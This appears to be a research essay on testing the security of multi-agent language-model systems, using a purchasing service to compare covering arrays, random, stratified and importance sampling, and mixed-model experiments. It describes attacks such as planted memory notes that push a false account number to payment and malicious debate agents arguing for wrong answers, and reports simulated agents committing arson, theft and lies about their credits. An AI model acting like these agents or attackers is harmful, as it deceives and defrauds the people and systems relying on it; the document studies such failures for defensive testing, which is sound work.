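Agents influence one another through text, and a failure may require several of them to make mistakes in turn. A false account number might get from a web page to a payment only if the search agent copies it, the negotiation agent passes it on, the coordination agent records it and the payment agent uses it. Suppose each agent makes its mistake only with one particular model and configuration. The failure then depends on eight settings, even though each mistake depends on only two. Covering every combination of eight settings would take at least 5⁶ × 4² = 250,000 tests.

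This example is oversimplified. A weaker model is more likely to copy the number but not certain to, so failures would also occur in other combinations, at lower rates. A short table could catch some of them if the company ran each test enough times.

Permissions are a clearer case. If three agents can redirect money only when each has one particular configuration, the company needs 3-way coverage to be sure of testing that combination. A 25-test table covers at most 25 of the 125 combinations of their configurations, leaving at least 80 per cent untested. If the company knows the rules, it can find this kind of problem with less work by computing a closure over the agents' permissions, as Spera proposes.

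The free text in an agent's memory is harder to cover. The table's single value "contaminated" stands for every note an attacker could plant. Testers of ordinary software often group inputs this way, assuming the program handles everything in a group alike, and they can sometimes justify that assumption from the code. But with a language model, one planted note may fail while a reworded version succeeds. Testers can therefore use a covering array to choose which population states to attack, but they have to choose the wording of the attacks some other way.

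Kuhn and colleagues warn that the method may also work less well for software whose behaviour depends on the order of events, which an ordinary covering array does not specify. Sequence covering arrays address this by including every relative order of any t events. Two tests are enough to cover every pair of events, one with all the events in some order and the other with that order reversed, if both orders are possible. *Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing* applies sequence covering arrays to the order of answers in multiple-choice questions, which can affect a language model's choice.

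Failure records are a poor guide to attackers who seek out rare combinations of settings. Covering arrays are useful against such attackers because, unlike random sampling, they provide a guarantee that doesn't depend on how likely each population state is. If two settings are enough to cause a failure every time, the array will expose it, even if only an attacker would produce that combination.

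### Repeating each test

That guarantee assumes that a bad combination fails every time. If it fails in only 5 per cent of runs, the probability of seeing at least one failure in n runs is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which first reaches 95 per cent at n = 59.

The purchasing service would then need at least 25 × 59 = 1,475 runs to cover pairs and 7,375 to cover triples. If a combination fails in only 0.5 per cent of runs, each test needs 598 runs, so covering pairs would take at least 14,950. Attacks succeeded at that rate against the most robust model in Dziemian and colleagues' competition. Tests can be repeated fewer times when the same pairs appear in several of them, but in a table of 25 tests every pair of configurations would appear exactly once.

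Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, similarly calculates that detecting a drop of 10 percentage points in an agent's success rate takes about 100 runs per scenario with conventional error rates. Bhardwaj estimates that a complex run on a leading model costs $5 to $15, so the 1,475 runs would cost about $7,400 to $22,000. But the experiments in *AgentAssay* averaged about 3 cents a run, and at that price the same runs would cost about $44. Whether the company can afford to test triples, or even larger combinations, depends mostly on how long its agents' tasks are and which models they use.

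Even with repeated runs, the table can count combinations as covered that the test never tried. For example, if the search agent crashes early, the payment agent never acts. Somebody also has to decide whether each run was a failure, which is harder when the possible failure is a hint about a price ceiling than when it is a payment.

### Tests of learning systems

Covering arrays had mediocre results in their most direct test on recent AI models. *M³-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) tested models that answer questions about pictures, using five kinds of changes to the image, such as blurring, and five kinds of changes to the wording, such as typing errors, each at four strengths. This made 400 combinations of an image change and a text change. The study selected questions that a model answered correctly without changes and after each of the 40 single changes. Qwen2.5-VL still got 29 per cent of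 these questions wrong under at least one combination, and Qwen3-VL got 26 per cent wrong, although fewer than 0.6 per cent of the answers to combined changes were wrong.

They then compared ways of choosing 25 of the combinations to test, using the share of vulnerable questions that each way exposed.

| How the tests were chosen | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 43% | 44% |
| Covering array for pairs | 53% | 57% |
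| Strongest changes first | 65% | 68% |
| Order learned from other models' failures | 80% | 80% |

The arrays treated the kind and strength of each change as four separate settings. If two of these had been enough to cause every failure, the arrays would have exposed every vulnerable question. They missed nearly half, so many failures depended on three or four settings. The comparison also suggests that records from older models are a good guide to testing a new one, which could help a company after an upgrade. The models were small and only answered questions, without tools or attackers. Their answers were also close to repeatable, with about 90 per cent of the Qwen models' failures recurring when Wan and Wang reran them.

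*TestifAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) estimates the results of larger combinations from tests of smaller ones. Three kinds of changes with six levels each, including "none", give 216 combinations. TestifAI runs the tests with one or two changes, trains a second model on the results and uses it to predict the 125 cases with all three. On five image and language classification tasks, its estimates of overall accuracy under three or four changes were off by less than 7 per cent, and it needed 60 to 80 per cent fewer model runs.

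This is useful for estimating average performance, but a security claim may depend on one bad case that hardly affects the average. TestifAI also relies on small combinations being informative about larger ones, which they aren't always. For example, the three bits in Anderson's device determine its public output only together.

### Uses with language-model agents

No published study appears to have used a covering array to test the security of language-model agents, alone or in a population. *Combinatorial Security Testing* (Simos, Leithner and colleagues, 2026) reviews ten years of research on using the method to find security vulnerabilities in general.

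The closest use of covering arrays with agents is for training. In *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Bai, Song and colleagues (2026) varied five parts of the software around a model, including its instructions, its tools and how it manages context. Three versions of each part gave 243 possible set-ups, from which they chose 18 so that every pair of versions of different parts appeared together exactly twice. On one benchmark, a small model trained across these set-ups completed 53 per cent of tasks in set-ups it had never seen, compared with 37 per cent for the same model trained in only one. The study did not look for security failures, but it shows that engineers can already describe agents' configurations as a table of settings.

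Other researchers test every combination of a few settings. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) presents an agent-auditing tool that can, for example, test two models with each of three memory files, repeat each run and randomise the order of the runs in case a provider changes a model halfway through. *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026) crosses six factors in 144 runs, one for each combination. This design can show which factors matter on average, but a failure that occurs in 5 per cent of runs of a single combination would have only a 5 per cent chance of appearing.

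Most work on groups of agents measures a different kind of coverage. *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria* (2026) checks whether tests have used each tool and each path for delegating work between agents. Tests could cover all of these with every agent on the same version. *FLARE* (2026), which generates tests automatically for multi-agent systems, describes a fault that testing combinations of settings could expose. After producing a video, an agent had to speak again to end the workflow, but the communication mode did not let any agent speak twice in a row. The agent's role and the communication mode were each reasonable alone, and a covering array that included both as settings would have tested them together.

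## What random and targeted sampling can establish

A covering array guarantees that certain combinations get tested, but the company cannot use a clean result to estimate how often its service would fail in use. Random sampling can put an upper limit on that rate, and the number of population states does not affect that limit. The distribution the tests are drawn from does, and this matters a great deal once somebody is trying to cause a failure.

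### What a clean record shows

Let p be the share of cases that end in a false payment, where a case is one population state together with the requests, web pages and messages that reach its agents. A case drawn at random passes with probability 1 − p, so N independent draws all pass with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. After N passes and no failures, the 95 per cent upper limit on p is the rate at which such a clean record would have had only a 5 per cent chance of occurring:

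(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/N.

Establishing a limit of 1 in 10,000 therefore takes 29,956 draws without a failure. At Bhardwaj's prices, these would cost about $900 at the low end and $150,000 to $450,000 for complex runs on a leading model.

The formula does not include the number of population states, so adding a seventh agent multiplies the states by 120 but leaves the required number of draws at 29,956. However, the company learns only about the share of draws that fail. If each of the 2.99 × 10¹² states is equally likely to be drawn, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 could still mean that about 299 million states always fail.

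The limit also applies only to the distribution that the company sampled. If the company draws the three kinds of memory equally often, the limit applies to a service in which a third of all memories are contaminated, and if it draws from last year's records, the limit applies to last year's suppliers. Littlewood and Strigini make the same point about conventional programs in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993). Test cases must be statistically representative of real use, and nobody then knew how to use reliability measured in one environment to predict reliability in another.

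The draws must be independent too. If the agents keep their notes from one test to the next, a single contaminated note can affect thousands of results, so the company must reset the agents to a freshly drawn state before every run.

Littlewood and Strigini also calculated that, for an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, a system that has run for a period t₀ without failure has a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) of running for a further period t without failure. By this formula, a service that has made 10,000 purchases without a false payment has only a 50% chance of making the next 10,000 without one. If it has made 30,000 without a false payment, its chance of making the next 10,000 without one is 75%.

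### Random draws compared with a covering array

Suppose a fault appears whenever certain settings, such as the agents' configurations, each take one particular value out of five. The table compares how many random draws are needed for a 95 per cent chance of hitting that combination with the smallest number of tests that could cover every such combination.

| Settings the fault needs | Share of states affected | Random draws | Covering array, at least |
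|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 25 | 74 | 25 |
| 3 | 1 in 125 | 373 | 125 |
| 4 | 1 in 625 | 1,871 | 625 |
| 6 | 1 in 15,625 | About 46,800 | 15,625 |

Random sampling needs about three times as many tests as the array and still misses the fault one time in twenty. But the array's advantage almost disappears if a bad pair fails in only 5 per cent of runs. Random sampling then needs 1,497 draws to catch the fault, and the array needs at least 1,475 runs, including repeats.

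Random draws can also catch faults that nobody planned for. The 74 draws have a 45 per cent chance of including a given combination of three configurations, whereas a 25-test array for pairs can include at most a fifth of those combinations. If a company doesn't know how many settings its failures involve, and its agents behave partly at random, I expect few alternatives to do better than a mixture of the two methods.

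### An attacker does not draw at random

Suppose the service makes a false payment whenever the payment agent has a contaminated memory, one particular model and one particular configuration. Contaminated memories occur in 1 purchase in 10,000, and the 4 models and 5 configurations are equally common. The failure rate in ordinary use is then 1 in 200,000, and 29,956 draws from ordinary use have a 14 per cent chance of including a failure. An attacker who contaminates the memory by planting a note raises the rate to 1 in 20. An attacker who can also tell when that model and configuration are running can make the attack succeed every time.

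The service is the same in all three situations, and only the distribution of cases differs. An average failure rate describes the risk to a company that nobody is attacking, or whose attackers behave as they did in the sample. If an attacker can choose the population state, the company needs to know the failure rate in the worst state the attacker can bring about.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes these two measures for single models. Each query has some probability of producing a harmful answer. The aggregate risk is the probability that at least one of n queries does so when each is asked once, and the worst-query risk is the highest probability for any single query. Ten thousand queries with a probability of 1 in 10,000 each have an aggregate risk of 63 per cent. A set in which one query has a probability of 63 per cent and the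 rest have zero has the same aggregate risk, but it is much more useful to an attacker, who can use that one query repeatedly.

They then use a small set of queries to forecast the worst query in a much larger set. They convert each query's probability p into a score, −log(−log p). Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises, so they fit a line to the top ten scores and extend it. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, the result was within a factor of ten of the true worst-query risk in 86 per cent of misuse tests. Across their settings, the forecast was too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method.

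Extrapolating from test queries is useful for deciding whether a model is ready for wide release. It is much weaker as a security guarantee, because Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution and that attackers do not adapt, so the extrapolation does not cover new kinds of attack.

### Sampling each kind of case separately

One remedy is to divide the cases into groups, or strata, and put a separate limit on each. The company could take the 20 combinations of the payment agent's model and configuration, contaminate the agent's memory in all of them, and draw 29,956 cases from each, for a total of about 600,000 runs. If it wants 95 per cent confidence that all 20 limits hold at once, it needs about 1.2 million runs, because each additional limit adds a chance of error.

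An attacker who can choose among the strata can then do no better than the worst of the 20 limits. This still assumes that the attacker cannot choose within a stratum, for example by writing a better note than any the testers drew.

An experiment with large groups shows how to stratify samples by the mix of agents. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked three models to write strategies for three games in which individual gain conflicts with the common good. For each game, each model wrote 512 strategies under a collective instruction and 512 under a selfish one, for a total of 9,216. The researchers then varied the number of selfish strategies in groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256 players, and drew 200 random groups for each composition.

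Willis and colleagues wanted an average, and 200 draws are more than enough to estimate one. The same draws would show little as a security test, because 200 draws without a failure only limit the failure rate in that composition to about 1.5 per cent. The players were also fixed programs that the models had written in advance, so a group of 256 took very little compute to run. The purchasing service would take more because it has to call its models at every step.

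### Making rare failures common

Importance sampling makes failures more common in the tests than in real use, then corrects for the difference. Each case x has a probability P(x) in real use and a different probability Q(x) in the tests. If the testers count each failure as P(x)/Q(x) instead of 1, the average over all the tests is an unbiased estimate of the real failure rate.

Suppose contaminated memories occur in 1 purchase in 10,000, and the company contaminates half of 1,000 test runs. Each failure in a contaminated run then counts as 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002 of a failure. If 50 of the 500 contaminated runs fail and no others do, the estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.0002/1,000, or 1 in 100,000. Ordinary sampling would need about 100,000 runs to see one such failure.

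Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate how often a model gives harmful answers. They make an unsafe version of the model by shifting its internal activations in a direction associated with harmful answers, sample from that version, and reweight each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. They choose how strongly to shift the model with the cross-entropy method, which picks the settings that would have made the harmful answers in a first batch of samples most likely. Their approach matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

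The same experiments show why a single run per case can mislead. Llama-3.1-8B received 313 harmful requests, with no attempt to trick it. It gave harmful answers to 1.6 per cent of them when it produced only its most likely answer. After 10,000 random samples per request, 74 per cent of the requests had produced at least one harmful answer. Angell and colleagues also found that harmless rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

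The correction works only if the tests can produce every failure that can happen in real use. The estimate omits any kind of failure that the tests cannot produce, and if a kind is merely very rare in the tests, the estimate will usually look precise but be too low. In the purchasing example, the 500 runs with clean memories produced no failures, but by themselves they only put an upper limit of about 0.6 per cent on the failure rate among clean cases, 600 times the estimate of 1 in 100,000. That figure is therefore a good estimate of failures through contamination but provides little information about other failures.

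Angell and colleagues' technique needs access to a model's activations and output probabilities, which a company that rents a model over the internet usually lacks. The corrected figure is still an average for ordinary use. It depends on contamination occurring in 1 purchase in 10,000, a rate that an attacker can change.

### Searching for bad cases

Adaptive search uses each result to choose the next test. The company might begin with random population states, keep those in which a false account number got closest to a payment, vary them slightly and repeat.

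How much this helps depends on whether testers can see near misses. A fault might need one particular configuration in each of six agents. If each correct configuration visibly moves the false number one agent further along, a tester can fix the agents one after another and will need at most 30 tests. If nothing unusual happens until all six are right, the search does no better than trying the 15,625 combinations in any order. Permissions that are dangerous only together can easily give no sign until all are present, although computing a closure over the rules would find them without any test runs.

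A failure found by targeted search shows that the property does not hold. A search that finds no failures does not establish the 3/N limit on the failure rate, because its tests are not independent draws from any distribution the company cares about. Finding no failures is only as strong a result as the claim that a real attacker would search no better, and attackers can see what worked against other companies.

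### Testing again after an upgrade

Evidence gathered before an upgrade may not all count after it. Littlewood and Strigini argue that even a repair can introduce a new fault, with no limit on how much worse it makes the system. The only way they see to gain confidence in the repair is to run the new version for a long time without a failure. On that view, the 29,956 draws start again each time one of the six agents gets a new model.

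A supplier's good record gives only limited assurance about its next upgrade. If n previous upgrades have all gone well and the company starts with no other knowledge, the expected probability that the next one goes well is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten good upgrades, the chance of a bad one is still 1 in 12. The formula treats upgrades as independent trials with the same chance of success, and Littlewood and Strigini think such assumptions are probably optimistic.

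Sequential testing can at least reduce the number of runs, because it does not fix that number in advance. After every run, the tester checks whether the results so far fit either an acceptable or an unacceptable failure rate much better than the other, and stops when they do. With 1 in 10,000 as acceptable, 1 in 1,000 as unacceptable and a 5 per cent risk of error each way, the standard test accepts a new version after about 3,270 clean runs. It rejects a version that fails twice in roughly the first 1,800, so a bad version usually takes relatively few runs to detect.

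The team has to set the stopping rule before testing starts, because repeating a failed test until it comes out clean shows nothing. The chance of wrongly passing at least one version also grows with the number of upgrades. If 20 successive versions all had the unacceptable rate, a test with a 5 per cent chance of passing each one would probably let at least one through.

### The limits of testing for very high reliability

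Engineers met these problems long before language models, when computers began to control aircraft. The usual requirement was less than one catastrophic failure in 10⁹ hours. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculated how long it would take to test for a similar requirement. A system that fails with probability 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour flight has a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours. The first failure would take an average of 1,141,550 years to occur with one copy under test and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

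Fixing the faults that random sampling finds is not enough to secure a system against attackers. Faults that often cause failures show up early, so those that remain rarely cause them. In one set of large systems that Littlewood and Strigini mention, about a third of the faults each caused an error roughly once in 5,000 years of running. Ordinary users could ignore such a fault, but an attacker who discovered one could trigger it every day.

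Both papers also examine a proposal that matters for mixed populations, having several different programs do the same job and vote on the result. The purchasing company might have three agents, each on a different model, check every new account. If each agent approves 1 in 1,000 false accounts and their errors are independent, at least two will be wrong about the same false account only about 3 times in a million. About 3,000 clean draws for each agent would support the 1-in-1,000 figure, and the 3-in-a-million figure appears to follow without further sampling.

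Establishing that programs fail independently takes an impractical amount of testing. Butler and Finelli give the example of programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours, instead of the once in 10 billion or so that independence would imply. A hundred years of testing would most likely show no joint failure. To confirm the 3 in a million, the company would need about a million draws of the whole voting system without a failure. There is also direct evidence against independence. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 separately written versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so when one program fails, another is more likely to fail too. A well-written false invoice is presumably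 hard for every model.

Testing can still support modest claims. The aviation figure is far stricter than 1 in 10,000, which is also the lowest rate of failure on demand that British nuclear guidelines of the time allowed anyone to assume for safety-critical software. Butler and Finelli add that a system is much easier to assess if it receives inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. A purchasing service may be such a system. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at its strictest level, but also acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

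### Testing an agent with unfamiliar partners

The negotiation agent deals with sellers' agents that the company has never seen, so the company has to sample those agents too. Researchers who train agents by trial and error have studied this problem for years.

The best-known design is Melting Pot, from DeepMind. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) separates a test scenario into a substrate, meaning the physical world and its rules, and a background population of other agents. The agents under test may train in the substrate for as long as their developers like, but they meet the background population only in the test. The background population consists of trained agents, so people don't have to design every test by hand. The first release had more than 80 scenarios for 2 to 16 players.

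The tests have three modes. In resident mode, the agents under test are the majority and must cope with a few strangers. In visitor mode, they are the minority and must fit in with the strangers' conventions. In universalisation mode, copies of a single agent fill every place, to show what would happen if everyone behaved that way. Leibo and colleagues explain the need for all three with the example of self-driving cars. A manufacturer cannot know whether its cars will be a small part of the traffic or most of it, and their share may change overnight if a competitor recalls its cars. The researchers also found that training agents to maximise the group's reward often made them less robust with strangers than training them to maximise their own.

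The protocol draws each tested agent independently. This suits the purchasing service badly because it penalises, by design, populations with a fixed division of labour. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) still emphasised unfamiliar individuals, typically mixed with familiar ones.

### Successors for language-model agents

The Concordia Contest applied this design to text-based situations. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on 25 teams that built agents for five situations, including haggling over prices and organising a strike. The organisers wrote the background players and tested the agents in 14 scenarios the teams had not seen, some with the best entries as partners. The average score was 0.426 on a scale from the worst possible result to the best. Only five entries did significantly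 better than a simple baseline agent, and several teams said their agents had scored much higher during development.

That drop is the best argument for keeping some partners secret. But every agent in the contest ran on the same small model, Gemma 2, so the partners differed only in their instructions and surrounding software. The contest also measured cooperation, and an agent can cooperate well while revealing a confidential price ceiling.

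*The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) did vary the model. Two agents each see a maze with about half the squares hidden and must agree on every move. The study tested 32 models alone and with copies of themselves, but only some mixed pairs, "to avoid combinatorial explosions". There are 992 possible mixed pairs, because it matters which model speaks first. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.77 together when o3 began and 0.62 when GPT-4.1-mini began.

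Testing each model with copies of itself takes less work than testing mixed teams, and could replace it if the results predicted how mixed teams perform. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026), they roughly did for the card game Hanabi, where teams combining Grok 3 Mini and o4-mini scored between the two same-model averages of 14.9 and 11.3. In the maze, however, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1-mini each did better with a copy of itself than they did together. The broadest figures come from *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), in which a statistical model fitted to 350 same-model results explained about 41 per cent of the variation in how much performance 188 mixed teams lost by having to collaborate. Tests with copies are therefore informative, but a company that relied on them would fail to predict most of the variation among mixed teams.

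All of these tests are limited by their small number of partners, which is easy to overlook when there are many runs. A test that runs 10,000 conversations with 10 sellers' agents still samples only 10 agents. Even if those agents were a random sample and none caused a failure, up to 26 per cent of all sellers' agents might still be able to cause one. *The Collaboration Gap* ran at least 50 dialogues for each mixed pair, which measures that pair well but adds no new partners. *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration* (2026) gives cost as the reason it did not examine the choice of partners more thoroughly.

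### Who decides which partners are representative

Hammond and colleagues argue that developers build and test AI systems in isolation, even though the systems will soon interact. They warn that training and competition could favour agents with undesirable dispositions, and recommend, among other measures, evaluating agents against diverse co-players. They also want studies of how well such tests match real deployments.

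Diversity is hard to define, so in practice whoever builds the test decides what counts as diverse. The Concordia organisers based their background players on common patterns of human behaviour, such as naive altruism and stubbornness, while Davidson and colleagues chose models from the most popular providers. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026) observes that research on agents with unfamiliar teammates has mostly varied the teammates' style of play, and that nearly all of it gives every agent the same goal. A seller's agent tries to get a higher price, so a pool of agents with the same goal would leave out the difference that matters most to the negotiation agent.

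Some researchers try to measure diversity instead of relying on judgement. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) holds back four whole families of partners for testing and checks, state by state, how often they act differently from the 80 training partners. *JaxAHT* (2026) describes a method that looks for the smallest set of teammates that covers the rest, like a covering array for behaviour. In small enough games, every possibility can be tested. Willis and colleagues recorded how each strategy responds to all 5,461 possible histories of a four-player, seven-round game, which was feasible because a player learns only how many of the three others cooperated in each round. But sellers' agents write sentences, and there is no agreed way to measure how much two negotiating styles differ.

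The company can settle the matter for agents it runs itself by listing them. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) assume this kind of control in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*. Their central concern is whether a test is valid, including whether its results agree with what happens in use. They recommend starting with simulation and then moving to real use in stages, with gradually rising stakes. This lets the company compare its sample of partners with those it actually meets.

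For outside agents, the company can sample from records of past sellers, but those records will become outdated. When Willis and colleagues simulated users who copy whatever earns others the most, selfish strategies came to dominate the larger groups, so a sample that was representative at the start would soon have included too few selfish agents. The records also won't contain a seller's agent that somebody builds next month to defraud this particular company. The company has to write such an agent itself, or pay somebody with no stake in the result to do it, and report that agent's success rate separately from the average.

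## Experiments that change the mix of models

To find out whether a failure comes from the mix of models, an experimenter has to change the models and keep everything else the same. Three studies from 2026 tried this: one in a simulated town, one with panels solving maths problems, and one with groups of agents that report to a manager. Their results differ, largely because mixing models protects against some kinds of failure and adds others.

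### Five simulated towns

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) ran five copies of a simulated town for 15 days, with ten agents in each. Every agent had a role, such as resource strategist or conflict mediator, and more than 120 tools for moving around, talking, trading and voting. Agents steadily used up energy and needed credits to restore it. They earned credits by presenting their achievements to the other agents, who voted on whom to reward. An agent died if it ran out of energy, and agents could also vote to remove one another. The rules forbade violence, theft and arson, but the agents had tools for all three.

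Roles, rules, tools and starting resources were the same in all five towns. In four of them, all ten agents ran on one model. The fifth had three agents on Gemini, three on Grok, two on Claude and two on GPT-5-mini. The offence counts below come from Emergence AI's web page, *EMERGENCE WORLD*.

| Town | Survivors out of 10 | Recorded offences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 |
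| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 |
| All four models | 3 | 352 |

The Grok agents committed all their offences in about four days, by which time they were all dead. The GPT-5-mini agents broke few rules but did not take the actions needed to survive, and all of them died within a week.

If every agent in the mixed town had fared as its model did alone, the five Claude and Gemini agents would have survived and the town would have had about 260 offences. Only three agents survived. The town had more offences than expected if the total of 352 is right, but fewer if the paper's breakdown by agent, which adds up to 237, is right. Neither source explains the difference. The 260 is based on the web page's counts for the other towns, so 352 is the fairer comparison, and it suggests that mixing made things worse. The paper also attributes 28 acts of arson to one agent, Flora, in one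 place and 56 in another.

Offences in the mixed town levelled off after about 11 days. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the agents may have begun to restrain one another. Emergence AI reports the simpler explanation that seven of the ten agents had died.

### How Claude and Grok agents changed

Akkil and colleagues also compared how often each model's agents offended in the two settings.

| Model | Share of actions that were offences, one-model town | Same, mixed town |
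|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% |

The Claude figure has attracted the most attention, and it comes from three actions by one agent. Flora, which ran on Gemini, had twice burned down the home of Kade, which ran on Claude. On the tenth day Kade threatened Flora and then stole credits from it twice. Emergence AI concludes that a safe agent can "learn" unsafe norms from its peers. Retaliation would explain Kade's actions at least as well, since Kade stole only from the agent that had attacked it.

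Three offences are too few to show whether Kade was more likely to offend in the mixed town. Kade committed none in 1,826 actions in the Claude town and three in 4,122 actions in the mixed town. If each action had been equally likely to be an offence in either town, there would have been a one-in-three chance of all three falling in the mixed town. Whatever its cause, the episode is still relevant to assurance because nobody in the Claude town burned down a home, so ten copies of Claude could have run there for months without showing how the model responds to arson.

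The Grok agents improved much more, from 4.6 to 0.4 per cent. Akkil and colleagues attribute this to the influence of a mostly law-abiding majority. But in the mixed town, Grok kept only three of its roles from the Grok town. Gemini took over Flora, whose instructions suggest destabilising rivals, and Anchor, whose instructions recommend physical confrontation. Both had taken part in the first day's fighting in the Grok town, so some of the improvement may come from giving Grok calmer roles. Comparing each Grok agent in the mixed town with the agent in the same role in the Grok town would separate the two explanations.

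Two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 offences in the paper's count, while the third Gemini agent committed three. A model's average can therefore be a poor predictor of a particular agent's behaviour, even within one town.

The towns also rank differently on different properties, which suggests that a population can look safest on one and worst on another. The Claude town had no violence, theft or arson, but it had the most confirmed lies. In 18 cases, an agent begged others for credits and claimed to have none while the town's ledger showed otherwise. In the mixed town, Akkil and colleagues confirmed 12 lies, none of them by a Claude agent. This is weak evidence that mixing Claude agents with other models made them more honest, because the town had only two Claude agents and a lie told to five neighbours counts as five.

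The study tested only one mix. Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times and say the overall pattern held, but they report figures from only one representative run of each. They used cheaper models rather than the developers' best ones. The study included no outside attacker. The agents' instructions also created temptations, because they listed punching as a way to gain influence while calling it a crime. Emergence builds autonomous agents and orchestration systems for businesses, according to Verdict, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

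Because of these limits, the percentages cannot be used to predict how a real population would behave. The experiment does show that a model's results among its own copies can be a poor predictor of the outcome in a mixed population. Dividing a task among agents can also affect security. *From Monoliths to Swarms* (2026) found that only one of four models could resist an attack on web agents, and that it lost this ability when several agents shared the task.

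### One malicious member on a panel

A panel of agents that check one another's work is a simpler setting and allows a cleaner comparison. In *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026) had three agents answer a question separately, then read one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds. They then replaced one of three identical agents with an honest or malicious agent that ran on a different model. They instructed the malicious agent to commit to a particular wrong answer and argue for it briefly. The table gives the original agents' final accuracy, excluding the newcomer's.

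| Original agents and task | Three alike | Honest newcomer | Malicious newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, hard maths | 41.8% | 71.1% | 21.8% |
| GPT-4.1, hard maths | 74.8% | 81.4% | 74.5% |
| Llama 1B, easier arithmetic | 40.1% | 43.7% | 33.2% |

An honest newcomer helped in every case. If an attacker takes over that newcomer, the panel loses the benefit and may do worse than three identical agents would. For Llama-3.1-70B, the difference between an honest and a malicious newcomer was 49 percentage points.

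Nilayam and colleagues prefer to measure harm by the share of changed answers that end up wrong. With Llama-3.1-70B, this was 89 per cent for three identical agents, 35 per cent with an honest newcomer and 90 per cent with a malicious one. From these figures they calculate a break-even point. If b is the benefit of an honest newcomer and h the harm done by a malicious one, adding a newcomer of unknown intent helps on average as long as the probability that it is malicious is below

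b / (b + h).

With b = 53.9 and h = 0.9 points, the break-even point is 98.4 per cent, which would make a different model worth adding even if it were almost certainly hostile. This figure is misleading because h leaves out how often the agents change their answers. Three identical Llama agents changed 12 per cent of their answers in the first round of revision, but 44 per cent with a malicious newcomer. Using final accuracy instead gives b = 29.3 and h = 20.0, which lowers the break-even point to 59 per cent. For the small Llama model it falls from 76.5 to 34 per cent, but for GPT-4.1 it rises from 88 to 96 per cent. Nilayam and colleagues note that the break-even point should be lower for anyone who minds a new error more than a missed correction, as a company paying invoices would.

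It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from the added model being different. On the hard maths problems, the added model was gpt-oss-120b, which may be better at maths than Llama-3.1-70B. The Llama agents' accuracy rose from 44 to 70 per cent after a single exchange, as one would expect if they were copying a more able model. Adding a different model of equal ability would have tested the effect of diversity alone, but the study included no such panel on these problems.

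### Diversity when an attacker is already present

In a further experiment, Nilayam and colleagues started with a panel that already contained a malicious copy of the original model, and replaced one of the two honest copies with an honest agent running on gpt-oss-120b. They measured how often the honest agents all began with the correct answer but at least one did not keep it.

| Original model and task | No attacker | Malicious copy | Malicious copy and honest newcomer |
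|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, hard maths | 13.6% | 30.8% | 6.1% |
| GPT-4.1, hard maths | 8.7% | 9.1% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4.1, science problems | 0.4% | 7.3% | 2.6% |

Replacing one of the two honest agents with gpt-oss-120b reduced the damage each time, although on the science problems the panel still lost correct answers more often than it did without an attacker. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of diversity, because the results include gpt-oss-120b's own answers. If gpt-oss-120b is harder to talk out of a correct answer, the figure improves even if the remaining original agent is as easy to mislead as before.

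An attack can also change individual answers without changing average accuracy. On hard maths, GPT-4.1 panels with and without a malicious copy each got 1,173 answers right. But 78 answers were right only without the attacker and another 78 only with it, apparently because the attacker's stubbornness sometimes kept the others from abandoning a correct answer. This matters because an attacker may want to corrupt only one decision, such as whether to approve a particular invoice, and not care if the panel does better on others.

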